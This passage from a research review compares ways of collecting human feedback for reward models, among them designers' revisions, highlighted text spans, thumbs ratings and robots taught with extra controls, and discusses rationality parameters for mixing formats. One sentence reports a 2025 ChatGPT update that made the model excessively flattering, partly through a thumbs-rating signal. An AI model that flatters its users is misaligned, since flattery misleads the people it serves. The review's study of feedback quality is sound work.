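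Revising avoids some of these conflicts. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout page on which the total cost is hard to find. One designer might highlight it with color and another might move it somewhere more prominent, but each fix produces a pair in which the revised page is better than the original. If they were ranking instead, they would have to choose between two existing pages, which may both fail to solve the problem. This is a good argument for revising, but it applies to anyone who can fix the page, not only to professional designers.

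The judges' own taste could also have affected the results. They didn't know which format they were looking at, but they were members of the research team, and team members judged both the pairs and the final models. If they happened to like the sort of page that designers' revisions produce, revising would look better on both measures, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

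The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns that reward models trained on pairs with deliberately added errors often learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the difference in quality. Repairs might leave traces too, but Wu and colleagues reduced this risk for revisions by taking the pictures of both pages from the same design program. The versions of Qwen2.5-Coder trained on sketches and revisions also made pages that people preferred, which would be unlikely if their reward models had learned only to spot an edit.

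### Is it better to have a few good pairs or many poor ones?

Designers produced almost 17 times as many rankings as revisions in the same amount of time. A developer who pays professionals by the hour needs to know whether revisions are worth the extra time.

We can roughly compare the formats by estimating how many of each format's pairs the judges would accept and subtracting the number they would dispute.

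| | Ranking | Commenting | Sketching | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs judges would accept | 523 | 87 | 115 | 49 |
| Pairs judges would dispute | 540 | 65 | 66 | 15 |
| Difference | −17 | 22 | 49 | 34 |

In the bottom row, the formats rank in the same order as the models trained on them. Sketching comes first because it combines fairly good pairs with moderate speed. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that sketching succeeded because about three times as much data made up for the lower quality of each pair.

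The estimate for ranking, though, is very sensitive to the percentage of rankings that judges accepted. If they had accepted 52.3% instead of 49.2%, ranking would have matched sketching. That 3.1-point change is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points for each format if the judges' 695 ratings were evenly spread, at about 174 per format. At the 62.4% agreement found by Peng and colleagues, the difference for ranking would be about 264, more than five times the difference for sketching.

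Developers shouldn't necessarily show designers easier pairs, because pairs with an obvious winner may teach a model little about subtle choices, as Wu and colleagues point out. But how well ranking does against the other formats clearly depends on which screens people rank. Nothing in the designer study suggests that comparisons are a poor format in general, and they did better than star ratings when people taught a robot to play cup-and-ball.

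The training method may also have put ranking at a disadvantage. Each reward model trained for 100 steps on 32 pairs at a time, regardless of how much data there was, and about half of the pairs came from a scoring program instead of the designers. The reward model for rankings therefore trained on each pair from the designers only once or twice, while the one for revisions trained on each pair about 25 times. Longer training might have made the large number of rankings more useful, or it might only have fit the model to more of the noise.

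Among the translation students, marking sentences improved the system more than correcting them did, for similar effort. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, so Kreutzer and colleagues made the effort roughly equal by training one system on all the markings and another on a fifth of the corrections. They scored each system by how much editing its translations would need to match a reference, so lower scores are better. The original system scored 58.6, the one trained on markings scored 57.4, and the one trained on a fifth of the corrections scored 57.9.

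Most students said they preferred correcting, which was also more familiar and more consistent, but marking improved the system more for the same effort. The difference is small, and scores of this kind can penalise a good translation for differing from the reference. Still, someone choosing a format based on these students' professional habits would probably have chosen the less efficient one.

### Highlighting faults without rewriting them

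If designers' revisions and sketches work well because they suit designers, similar feedback should lose its advantage among people who don't use it at work. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* partly tests this. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that a small language model gave to questions about restaurant reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and AI research. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy", and said which answer was better.

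The language model, not the annotators, rewrote the answers. It fixed one disliked passage at a time, producing a new version of the answer at each step. The researchers paired each version with the one before it, which gave 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

This is very close to what designers did in the sketching interface. In both studies, a person pointed at a fault and said what was wrong, and a language model tried to fix it.

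The researchers then trained models on different kinds of pairs, and human judges compared the results. The comparisons produced these Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

| Pairs used for training | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Better and worse of two answers | 1465 |
| One answer before and after its first repair | 1525 |
| One answer before and after all its repairs | 1612 |
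| Each repair step, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Each repair step, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last row and ordinary comparisons means the model trained on repairs should win about 73% of the time, though the study's confidence interval implies the true figure could be between 51% and 81%. An automated judge made many more comparisons and found a larger gap with less uncertainty, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is unclear. The advantage doesn't depend on having more pairs, since using only 277 of the repair steps lowered the rating by just 14 points.

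The richer feedback took little extra time, probably because most of the work was in reading. Annotators spent 455 seconds per pair of answers when they chose the better answer and highlighted passages, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose. The designers' revisions were slow because the designers made the repairs themselves. A developer may be able to avoid much of the trade-off between quality and quantity by having a model do the rewriting, but only if the model can make the repairs, which it had trouble doing from the designers' broader comments.

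Agreement between annotators would have been a bad basis for choosing the format. They agreed moderately about which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all about which passages to highlight, yet the highlights produced the better model. Two people can highlight different passages in a long answer and both be pointing out real faults, but if they prefer different answers from the same pair, the reward model gets contradictory training data.

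The study doesn't report the annotators' occupations, so some of them may have edited text for a living. But probably none of them highlighted passages and ticked reasons from a list of 19 complaints as part of their ordinary work. If none did, feedback on particular faults beat comparisons even though it didn't match how the annotators usually worked. The simplest explanation for the designers' results is then that the format itself helps, because a pair made from a repair shows the model what was wrong and what would be better, whoever points out the fault.

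Designers may still have made better revisions because they knew the software, and neither study can separate that benefit from the advantage of the revision format. To separate the two, researchers would need to test a second group of experts with the opposite habit, such as competition judges who rank finished designs but seldom alter them. If the judges gave their best feedback by ranking and the designers by revising, that would be a reason to give the two groups different formats.

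A profession's habits may still help developers choose a format for everyone. Designers probably comment on, draw on and revise screens because these are good ways to explain and fix problems. That would be a reason to try the same formats with non-designers who judge screens.

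## What happens when people may choose how to give feedback?

Developers can offer several feedback formats and let each person choose, instead of working out which format suits whom. Many chatbots do this by pairing a thumbs-up button with a comment box. Having a choice could improve feedback even if people's preferences don't predict which format they use best, because people may take more care over work they have some say in. It could also lead more people to give feedback.

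### What users ask for

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback on those features. They then designed a new feedback tool with eBay, and 13 eBay users tried it in one-hour interviews. The users imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong, for example by giving a biased answer, and showed how they would report it.

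Participants mostly preferred a thumbs-up and thumbs-down to a five-star scale, which one of them said had "too many shades of gray". Most also liked having a short list of reasons to tick and an optional comment box. This fits Preston and Colman's experiment with restaurant ratings, in which people found two-point scales quick but bad at expressing their feelings. Adding an optional comment to a thumbs rating lets people explain more if they want to, while keeping it quick for those in a hurry.

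However, the users did not always intend to use the formats they liked. Most thought attaching a screenshot of the problem could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't bother.

Frik and colleagues were testing usability, so they did not measure whether the feedback was accurate or would improve a model. Feedback in a popular format can do harm. They cite OpenAI's account of a 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which OpenAI partly blamed on a training signal that drew on users' thumbs ratings. This doesn't show that thumbs ratings are worse than other formats, since people who enjoy flattery might also favor it when comparing responses.

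*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of people's feedback, but not its accuracy. The researchers built a chatbot with extra tools for giving feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions of a text side by side, or get help turning a vague complaint into an instruction. Twenty people did one writing task with these tools and another with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers then classified every message containing feedback.

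| | ChatGPT | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that refer to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Messages that say what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded messages | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the finished text (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Perceived productivity (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

People's feedback became more specific and more relevant to the task, but their satisfaction hardly changed. A developer who asked only about satisfaction would have seen no reason to add the tools.

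People also felt that the tools helped them express their feedback, but the improvement in clarity was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the tools may still have made feedback clearer. Some people kept sending vague requests such as "Need one more version".

Part of the improvement comes from the format itself, because a comment attached to a highlighted sentence shows what needs changing even if the person who wrote it is no more thoughtful than before. The software also added the highlighted passages to people's messages, which may account for some of the extra length. Because the researchers did not train a model on the messages, we don't know whether the more specific ones would have improved a model more.

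### Teaching a robot minigolf

In *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning*, Beierling and Vollmer (2024) measured what a robot learned when people had several ways to teach it. Everyone used comparisons, because people had taught a robot better with comparisons than with star ratings in the cup-and-ball experiment, which Vollmer also worked on.

Thirty-three people in Bielefeld, Germany, taught a robot arm to putt a ball into a hole. The arm made two attempts at a time, and the person marked one, both or neither as good. The lesson ended after 40 pairs. Fifteen people, chosen at random, could give only these comparisons, while the other 18 could also use six other controls.

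The people with the extra controls got far more hits (p = 0.0007). They were also more satisfied with the system, rating it 4.17 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 in the other group (p = 0.022). Their robots got a first hit after about 18 attempts instead of 35, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

*The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025) appears to report the same experiment in more detail, since the group sizes, satisfaction scores and usability scores are identical. It therefore doesn't count as a second success, but it gives the numbers of hits. Out of 80 attempts, robots averaged 25.6 hits with the extra controls and 8.3 without them. The medians were 26.5 and 5, so a few exceptional teachers can't explain the gap. If one person were picked at random from each group, the robot taught with the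 extra controls would have more hits about 84% of the time.

The table shows how people used each control and what they thought of it. The last column gives the correlation between hitting the target and using a control or setting it higher.

| Control | What it does | People who used it | Share of all uses | Usability (out of 100) | Correlation with hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Marks an attempt as one to follow | 56% | 18% | 79 | −0.03 |
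| Speed | Makes all movements faster or slower | 94% | 12% | 80 | 0.24 |
| Correction | Marks an attempt as one to avoid | 94% | 23% | 74 | −0.07 |
| Save and reload | Stores an attempt and returns to it later | 88% saved, 50% reloaded | 17% and 4% | 73 | 0.01 and −0.01 |
| Exploration | Makes new attempts more or less varied | 81% | 26% | 69 | −0.21 |
| Demonstration | Lets the person move the arm by hand | 25% | 0.67% | | |

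Some of these figures don't match the stated group sizes. The percentages in the third column fit 16 people, not 18, and an average of 3.31 is possible with 16 whole-number answers but not with 15. These discrepancies are too small to explain the threefold difference in hits.

In Beierling and Vollmer's study, people ranked guidance highest overall among the controls, usually first or second, but using it had no measurable relation to success. This is a clear reason not to assume that the best-liked control is the most useful, but it is weak evidence that guidance was useless.

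One reason is that marking an attempt as guidance changes the robot's later attempts, but the analysis related each attempt to the controls people used at that point. Another is that the software also treated every saved attempt as guidance, without telling the person who saved it. Many attempts counted as "no guidance" in the analysis therefore affected the robot just as guidance did, which would hide much of any benefit.

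The positive result for speed is also hard to interpret. Its p-value implies that the correlation is based on about 75 data points, while the correlation for guidance is probably based on a thousand or so. The researchers may have averaged over people for only one of these correlations, and averages usually correlate more strongly than single attempts. The correlation for exploration may also partly reflect reverse causation, because people turned exploration down once the robot had started hitting the target.

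### Extra controls are not the same as a choice

In the minigolf study, both groups gave comparisons on every pair of attempts, and one group could also give other information. Choosing a format normally means using one instead of another, so the result does not show that people teach better when they can choose how.

Suppose two judges review the summary that says a tenant owes her flatmate rent, when the flatmate actually owes her. One judge can only compare it with a second summary. The other makes the same comparison and adds, "The flatmate owes the rent, not the writer." The second judge's feedback is more useful because it includes that comment, not because she had a choice. A judge required to give both a comparison and a comment would have supplied the same information.

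The extra controls also let people make some changes faster than they could with comparisons. If every putt stopped short of the hole, someone with the speed control could immediately make the arm swing faster, while someone with only comparisons had to wait until the software happened to propose a harder swing and then mark it as good.

Beierling and Vollmer did not include a third group that had the same controls but no say in when to use them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the controls and how much, if any, came from the freedom to choose among them.

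The groups may also have differed in general ability. Half of the people with extra controls had a university degree, compared with 3 of the 15 without them. Even with random assignment, groups this small can differ by chance. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though.

We also can't attribute the higher satisfaction to choice, because the more satisfied people had robots that hit the target three times as often, which was an obvious reason to be happier.

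### People do not always choose what works

The experiment provides more evidence about how people choose to give feedback. Only a quarter of participants opened the demonstration screen, and only two completed a demonstration, even though the button was prominent and the researchers had explained it.

People probably made a mistake by hardly using demonstrations, which were one of the most powerful formats. Beierling and colleagues report that a strategy that included demonstrations could teach the task in fewer than 20 movements. They suggest that people may have found demonstrating tiring, been intimidated by the robot, or not understood what a demonstration would add. The other controls needed only a click. A developer who removed demonstrations because people rarely chose them would have made the system worse for anyone who knew how to use them.

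People also sometimes used the controls in ways that could mislead the robot. Some marked an attempt as one to avoid even though it had brought the robot closer to the goal. The software allowed this because the researchers wanted to see what people would do without restrictions.

People used exploration more than any other control, though they liked it least. It made up 26% of all uses but mostly ranked fourth or fifth, and many people called it "not useful". Guidance ranked highest, but only about half of the group ever used it. Similarly, most of the translation students said they preferred correcting, but they chose marking more often. A developer who wants to give people their preferred format could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether she asks them or watches what they do.

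The order in which people use formats may matter too. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, dividing a limited budget between demonstrations and evaluations of what the arm did. They tended to evaluate earlier and demonstrate later, and the preliminary results suggest that men and women may have used different strategies.

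That order may be the wrong way round. Beierling and colleagues cite research by Bıyık and others (2022), in which demonstrations were most valuable at the start of teaching and comparisons were better for later refinements. A robot can learn roughly what to do from a demonstration, whereas it may learn from early evaluations only that one poor attempt was slightly better than another. The tasks and learning methods differed, so this is only a hint. People might still start with evaluations because they take less work and let people see what the robot can already do.

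Almost everyone used the speed control, which was easy to understand, had a visible effect and probably helped, so these findings don't mean that people choose badly in general. This fits the usability research, where people were best at spotting differences they could see. The effects of demonstrations and exploration are harder to foresee, and people most need advice in those cases.

### Does choosing make people try harder?

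Choice could still improve feedback by making people feel responsible for it. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants described a similar feeling, with one saying of the text written with the extra tools, "I feel I own the FeedbackGPT output more because I have better control." People also wrote longer and more specific feedback, although the tools themselves could explain that.

Kutscher and Eid's experiment with rating scales comes closest to testing whether having a choice motivates people. Even people who chose to keep their original scale used it better afterwards. Choosing may have made them more careful, but answering the same questions a second time could explain the improvement equally well.

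*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) gives a broader review and describes several benefits of giving people control. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. Parra and Brusilovsky (2015) found that people considered the same recommendations of academic papers more relevant when they could adjust the system that made them.

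These results concern whether people accept a system's output, whereas an annotator's job is to notice what is wrong with it. If having a say makes the same recommendations look better, it might also make annotators more lenient towards a chatbot they feel they have helped to shape. The research on control is therefore good evidence that choice makes people happier, but not that it makes their judgements more accurate.

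More control also has drawbacks. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies in which it increased cognitive load, and people sometimes responded by using the controls less. Nine of the 20 people who tried the extra writing tools felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. One participant reported a higher cognitive load from the comments but also felt more productive and in control. Moderate extra effort may be worthwhile for people who care about the result, as these participants presumably did about their own writing, but an annotator judging hundreds of chatbot answers may not think so.

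Choosing a format might also improve feedback by raising people's expectations of how well they will do. When Moser and Zumbach gave students false learning-style labels, the students did better with material that matched the label. Someone who has picked comments presumably expects to be good at them, which might have a similar effect. The benefit then wouldn't depend on the preference being right, and an annotator might gain as much from being told that a format suits her. Such a gain would be a choice effect, or resemble one, and wouldn't support the matching claim.

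### Feeling that feedback works

In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments, people judged a system whose accuracy never changed, and most groups thought it had. That is a reason to be cautious when people choose a feedback format, see the system improve and naturally conclude that they chose well.

In the first experiment, 107 online workers checked a system that was supposed to find human faces in photographs. They saw three rounds of 30 images, and the system was right 80% of the time in every round. Some workers only said whether each result was correct. Others also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces. Half of the conditions included a false statement that the system would learn from this feedback, and a 45-second pause between rounds while it supposedly updated.

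The second and third experiments used a program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science, and it was again always 80% accurate. One group gave no feedback, another group corrected the classification and rated how relevant the program's five key words were, and the last group also changed the list of words. The second experiment had 144 online workers. The third experiment had 94 students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had made the program seem to improve.

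| | Faces | Text, online workers | Text, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy over the three rounds | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Accuracy people perceived | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Effect of the type of feedback on perceived accuracy | Borderline | None found | None found |
| Effect of the type of feedback on trust | None found | None found | None found |

Honeycutt and colleagues' results are weaker than the claim in their abstract that giving feedback on the faces lowered people's trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy. The difference in estimated accuracy between the two types of feedback had a reported p-value of 0.050, which they treat as not significant, and there was no significant difference in trust. People who drew boxes did think the system had worsened more over time, but this difference was only just significant. Everyone in the experiment gave some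 kind of feedback, so it can't show how they would have felt without giving any. An earlier study by the same team did find lower trust, but the new experiment reused some of that study's data, so it isn't an independent check.

The changes over time are better established. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that errors about faces are obvious and memorable, so people think less of the system as they see more errors. It is harder to judge which five words best identify a history passage, and people may gradually come to accept the program's reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two tasks differed in other ways. For instance, only the text program gave reasons for its answers.

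People believed their feedback was working even when it had no effect, which is the most worrying detail for a developer who lets people choose a format. Workers who had been told that the face detector was learning gave it an average of 4.71 out of 7 for whether it "correctly uses my feedback", although it used none. With the text program, even people who gave no feedback thought it had improved. A user who switches to her favorite format and reports that the chatbot now understands her better may be right, but her impression alone is poor evidence.

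Everyone in these experiments had to use the format they were given, so the results don't directly show what happens when people can choose. The experiments could still have shown whether a more demanding format makes people more careful. Honeycutt and colleagues knew the right answers and checked how often each person spotted the system's errors, but they used this only to exclude careless participants. Comparing these scores between people who drew boxes and people who only answered yes or no would have tested accuracy as well as opinion.

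### Do satisfied annotators do more work, or better work?

Letting people choose how to give feedback might keep them giving it, even if the choice doesn't affect their accuracy. That would matter because most users give almost no feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any.

A small increase in the amount of feedback could compensate for a small loss of accuracy. In the earlier example with a 2-point benefit from matching, judges were 73% accurate when everyone used comparisons and 72% accurate when they chose for themselves. Out of 100 judgements, comparisons give 73 right and 27 wrong, while free choice gives 72 right and 28 wrong. The surplus of right over wrong judgements is therefore 46 with comparisons and 44 with free choice. If each judgement carries the same amount of information, judges who could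 choose would need to make only about 5% more judgements to reach the same surplus.

The calculation works only if the errors are random. If many judges who prefer star ratings rate confident answers too highly, collecting more of their ratings will reinforce that error in the reward model.

There is little evidence that choice produces even that 5%. In the minigolf experiment, everyone judged the same 40 pairs, so nobody could show enthusiasm by judging more. Honeycutt and colleagues also fixed the amount of feedback. In the writing experiment, two people gave up on a conversation with ordinary ChatGPT and started again, while nobody did so with the extra tools. The difference is in the expected direction, but two people out of 20 are too few to establish it. The same participants wrote more than twice as much per message with the tools but were no more satisfied, so satisfaction can't easily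 explain the increase.

It is just as uncertain whether satisfied annotators are more careful, and time spent is not a reliable sign of care. In Honeycutt and colleagues' text experiments, online workers took 19 minutes on average and students took 24. The researchers suggest that the workers hurried because they earned a flat fee. Yet only 5 of 149 workers failed the accuracy check, compared with 10 of 104 students. The workers all had good records on the site, so they may have been better at the task. Choosing experienced annotators might therefore improve accuracy more than making the work more pleasant.

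Users often raise concerns other than the format, such as whether their feedback will have any effect. Some of the eBay users doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem, and a tool designed specifically for AI features made them more confident that the company would act on it. One of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said that if a task takes seven prompts to get right, "I probably won't even try anymore." Evidence that their feedback makes a difference may motivate people like these more than another way to give it.

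## What does a mixture of formats do to the reward model?

If annotators can choose their format, the developer receives star ratings from one person, edits from another and comparisons from a third, and has to train a single reward model on all of them. To do that, she has to model how an annotator's opinion of a summary leads to each kind of response, and estimate how reliable each annotator is in each format. A mistake in either can distort the reward model even when every annotator is careful.

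### One formula for several formats

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a theory that much of the later work on mixed formats builds on. The theory treats all feedback as a choice between possible responses, even when the person doesn't see them listed.

The developer first lists the responses the person could have given. The developer then links each response to something the system could do, because a reward model scores summaries or robot movements, not clicks. Finally, the developer models the person as giving each response with a probability proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the reward of the behavior linked to that response. Dividing this expression by its sum over all the possible responses gives the probability.

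β is the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the person picks at random, and as it grows, she picks the best response more reliably. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by supposing that we know only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. Among the patterns of choice that fit this fact, the exponential one requires the fewest further assumptions. That is a good reason to use it when we know little about people, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

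The table applies the theory to the tenant's faulty summary, "I owe my flatmate two months' rent. Can I keep the deposit?"

| Format | Responses the judge could have given | What each response stands for | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | This summary or a second one | The summary she picks | The one she picked is probably better than the other |
| Correction | Every edit she could have made | The summary after that edit | Her version is probably better than other edits would have produced |
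| Demonstration | Every summary she could have written | The summary she writes | Hers is probably better than almost anything else she could have written |

For a comparison, this is the Bradley and Terry formula that reward models normally use, with the gap between the two scores multiplied by β. Corrections and demonstrations are harder because the developer has to guess what else the person considered. Suppose the judge changes "I owe my flatmate" to "My flatmate owes me" but doesn't add that the flatmate left in March. If the developer assumes she considered adding it, the reward model learns that the date probably isn't worth adding. This is useful if she thought about the date but misleading if she was in a hurry. Jeon and colleagues also describe a more cautious reading, which treats an edit as a comparison between the versions before and after it. This requires less guessing, but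 the reward model learns less from each edit.

Ratings need a further assumption about how people use the scale, because a rating doesn't pick one summary over another. Jeon and colleagues cover only the simplest case, in which a person rewards or punishes a robot. They cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so they interpret a reward as "better than I expected" and a punishment as "worse than I expected". The same summary could then get a thumbs-up from someone used to bad summaries and a thumbs-down from someone used to good ones.

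For longer scales, *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a judge has a somewhat noisy opinion of each item and a set of thresholds between one rating and the next, which needn't be evenly spaced. If a summary has a reward of 0, a lenient judge with thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 1 will most likely give it four stars (a 46% chance), while a strict judge with thresholds at −1, 1, 2 and 3 will most likely give it two (also 46%). Both think equally well of the summary, but a reward model that uses the stars without adjusting for each judge's thresholds will treat them as disagreeing about it.

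### What happens when β is wrong

Suppose two people each compare two outputs whose rewards differ by 1. One person has a β of 2 and the other a β of 0.5, but the developer assumes β is 1 for both.

| | Person with β = 2 | Person with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often she picks the better output | 88% | 62% |
| Gap the reward model infers, assuming β = 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Information about the gap in each answer | 0.42 | 0.06 |

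The reward model can infer gaps only from people's answers. If β were 1, a gap of 2 would produce 88% and a gap of 0.5 would produce 62%, so the model infers gaps of 2 and 0.5.

The bottom row gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down an unknown number. Here it is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better output. The first person's answer carries about seven times as much information as the second's. Even if the developer knew both values of β, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.3 after 100 answers from the first person and about 0.8 after 100 from the second.

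If everyone had the same β, a wrong value would matter much less. With plenty of data, every gap between scores would be too large or too small by the same factor, so the best output would still get the highest score. In a mixture, the errors distort trade-offs. Suppose that stating the debt correctly and including the question about the deposit are equally important in a summary, but the first person judges only pairs that differ in the debt and the second only pairs that differ in the question. The reward model will give the debt four times as much weight, and a language model trained on its scores will leave out the question too readily.

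A more reliable person doesn't always provide more information, though. If the gap is 3, the first person picks the better output 99.8% of the time, which reveals little except that the gap is large. The second picks it 82% of the time, and each of her answers carries nearly four times as much information about the gap's size, because her occasional mistakes help show how close the two outputs are.

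### Can developers estimate β?

Researchers have often set β to a fixed value, such as 1, for every format. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this harms reward learning. They simulated people who taught a robot to cross a grid of colored squares through demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. Each simulated person first gave 20 pieces of feedback for goals the software already knew, so it could estimate β. The software then had to work out a new goal from five more pieces.

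When the feedback was very noisy, the software learned much better with the estimated β than with a β of 1, and about as well as with the true value.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose the software has to infer whether output A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1. A is really better, but the person picks B by mistake. Her answer multiplies the odds of the wrong conclusion by e^β. That is 2.7 if the software assumes a β of 1, but 148 if it assumes a β of 5, which is enough for a single mistake to make the wrong conclusion appear almost certain.

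Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. But the tests behind this advice used one format at a time. When a developer mixes formats and has plenty of data, setting β too low for one format inflates the gaps inferred from that format, as happened with the first person in the table. The advice is probably safest when data are scarce.

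Estimating β also can't correct every kind of mistake. It helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to extreme moments, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, software given the exact bias often did far better. Judges who believe confident statements too readily would pose a similar problem, because a lower β would give their judgments less weight, but the reward model would still treat their errors as random and learn to favor confident answers.

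The most informative format also changed with β. Demonstrations were best when people were reliable and comparisons were best when they weren't, even if people were equally reliable in both formats. The number of options helps explain this. Suppose a judge could write any of 100 summaries, one with a reward of 3 and the rest with a reward of 0. With a β of 2, she writes the best one 80% of the time, but with a β of 0.5 she does so only 4% of the time. If she only compares the best summary with one of the others, she picks it more than 99% of the time with a β of 2, and still 82% of the time with a β of 0.5. A developer could therefore be right to ask one annotator for demonstrations and another for comparisons, based on their measured reliability rather than their preferences.

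In a small study, seven real people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Estimating β improved what the software learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people got almost entirely right. It helped especially when the software used the estimates to decide which format to ask for. However, the researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. The study therefore shows that estimating β helps when formats differ greatly in difficulty, but it doesn't show how much their difficulty differs in ordinary annotation.

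This method of estimating β requires people to pursue a goal someone else has given them. A developer can tell an annotator to prefer the shorter of two summaries and count her mistakes, but the count won't show how reliably she applies her own idea of a good summary. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that estimating β in practice remains an open question.

### Do several formats teach more than one?

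The broadest comparison of formats, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. Software, not people, generated the feedback from the simulators' true scores and the behavior of agents that had already learned the tasks. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give one score to a whole group of similar situations) and comparisons between two such groups.

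Comparisons had no general advantage. The two kinds of description usually trained the best agents, although demonstrations did best for a swimming robot.

The simulation may have made descriptions look better than they would with real people. Their scores were averages of the simulator's exact rewards for single moments, while most of the other formats were used to judge clips of up to 50 steps. No person could score thousands of groups of robot positions so precisely. The ratings were also unrealistically regular, because the software divided the true scores into ten equal bands. Metz and colleagues then trained the reward model to reproduce the ratings as if they were amounts of reward. That is reasonable with equal bands, but it would go wrong if some judges were lenient and others strict.

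When the researchers added random errors, reward models trained on descriptions lost the least agreement with the true scores, while those trained on ratings or comparisons lost more. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

This ranking depends on how the researchers simulated mistakes, and they concede that their assumptions were simple. They simulated mistakes in demonstrations by slightly altering recorded positions and movements at random, whereas a real person might misunderstand the task or choose a bad strategy. A reward model's agreement with the true scores was also a poor predictor of how well it trained agents. For a simulated humanoid, some reward models agreed poorly with the true scores but trained agents nearly as good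 as the experts.

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each format and averaged the models' scores. For one simulated robot, the combined model did as well as the best single format. For another, it did no better than the average single format, or worse. Corrections were the weakest format in preliminary tests. Every pair of formats that excluded them did better than either format alone, and larger combinations also improved when they excluded them. Adding a format can therefore make the reward model worse, so a developer who lets annotators choose may receive a lot of data in a format she would rather have left out.

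The separate reward models also produced scores on different scales, so in those preliminary tests the researchers had to rescale the scores before averaging them. Baur and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of combining models after training. Their method instead fits a single reward to all the ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops together. It uses a separate formula for the probability of each format's feedback and multiplies the probabilities, as Jeon and colleagues had proposed. In simulations, this method did better than learning from any one format, and the trained agents were more robust to changes in their environment. Developers no longer have to set each format's weight by hand, but the value of β still affects how strongly each answer counts.

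Another way to avoid incompatible scales is to turn all feedback into comparisons, as Wu and colleagues did with designers' comments, sketches and revisions. Baur and colleagues object that this can obscure information specific to a format and doesn't work for every kind of feedback. Converting feedback also leaves the problem of β unsolved, because a pair from a careful revision and a pair from a hurried click will count equally unless the developer gives them different weights.

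In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues studied how an ideal teacher should use several feedback formats. Their teacher was again simulated and never made a mistake, which amounts to an infinite β. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible goals the most when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons narrowed them down the most when feedback was unlimited. A perfect demonstration shows that one route is at least as good as any other from the same starting point, but not which of two bad routes is worse. Comparisons can rank any two routes, so enough of them reveal more.

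In the same study, demonstrations combined with another format left almost no error in new environments when an algorithm chose where and what to teach. But with that algorithm, each format on its own also reached zero error in one of the two test domains and almost zero in the other, so mixing formats could hardly improve the results.

The choice of what to judge made a clearer difference. In a simulated world with lava, the software learned less from comparisons of randomly chosen routes than from emergency stops. Most of the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. A format can therefore look better only because people use it at more informative moments.

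In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), fifteen people taught a robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to a table. With the paper's new method, each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. With the three other methods, people gave either six demonstrations, or two demonstrations and four preferences. In every task, the new method produced movements closer to the ideal than at least two of the other methods did.

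The rival methods also learned from the feedback in different ways, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference in results. Mehta and Losey's simulations provide a fairer test because they kept the method the same and changed only the formats, and three formats did better than one or two. Variety seems to have mattered less to the participants, whose answers about whether they liked giving different types of feedback didn't differ significantly between methods. This is reasonable evidence that a well-designed mixture can help a robot learn, but the researchers had fixed the mixture in advance.

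### What changes when annotators choose

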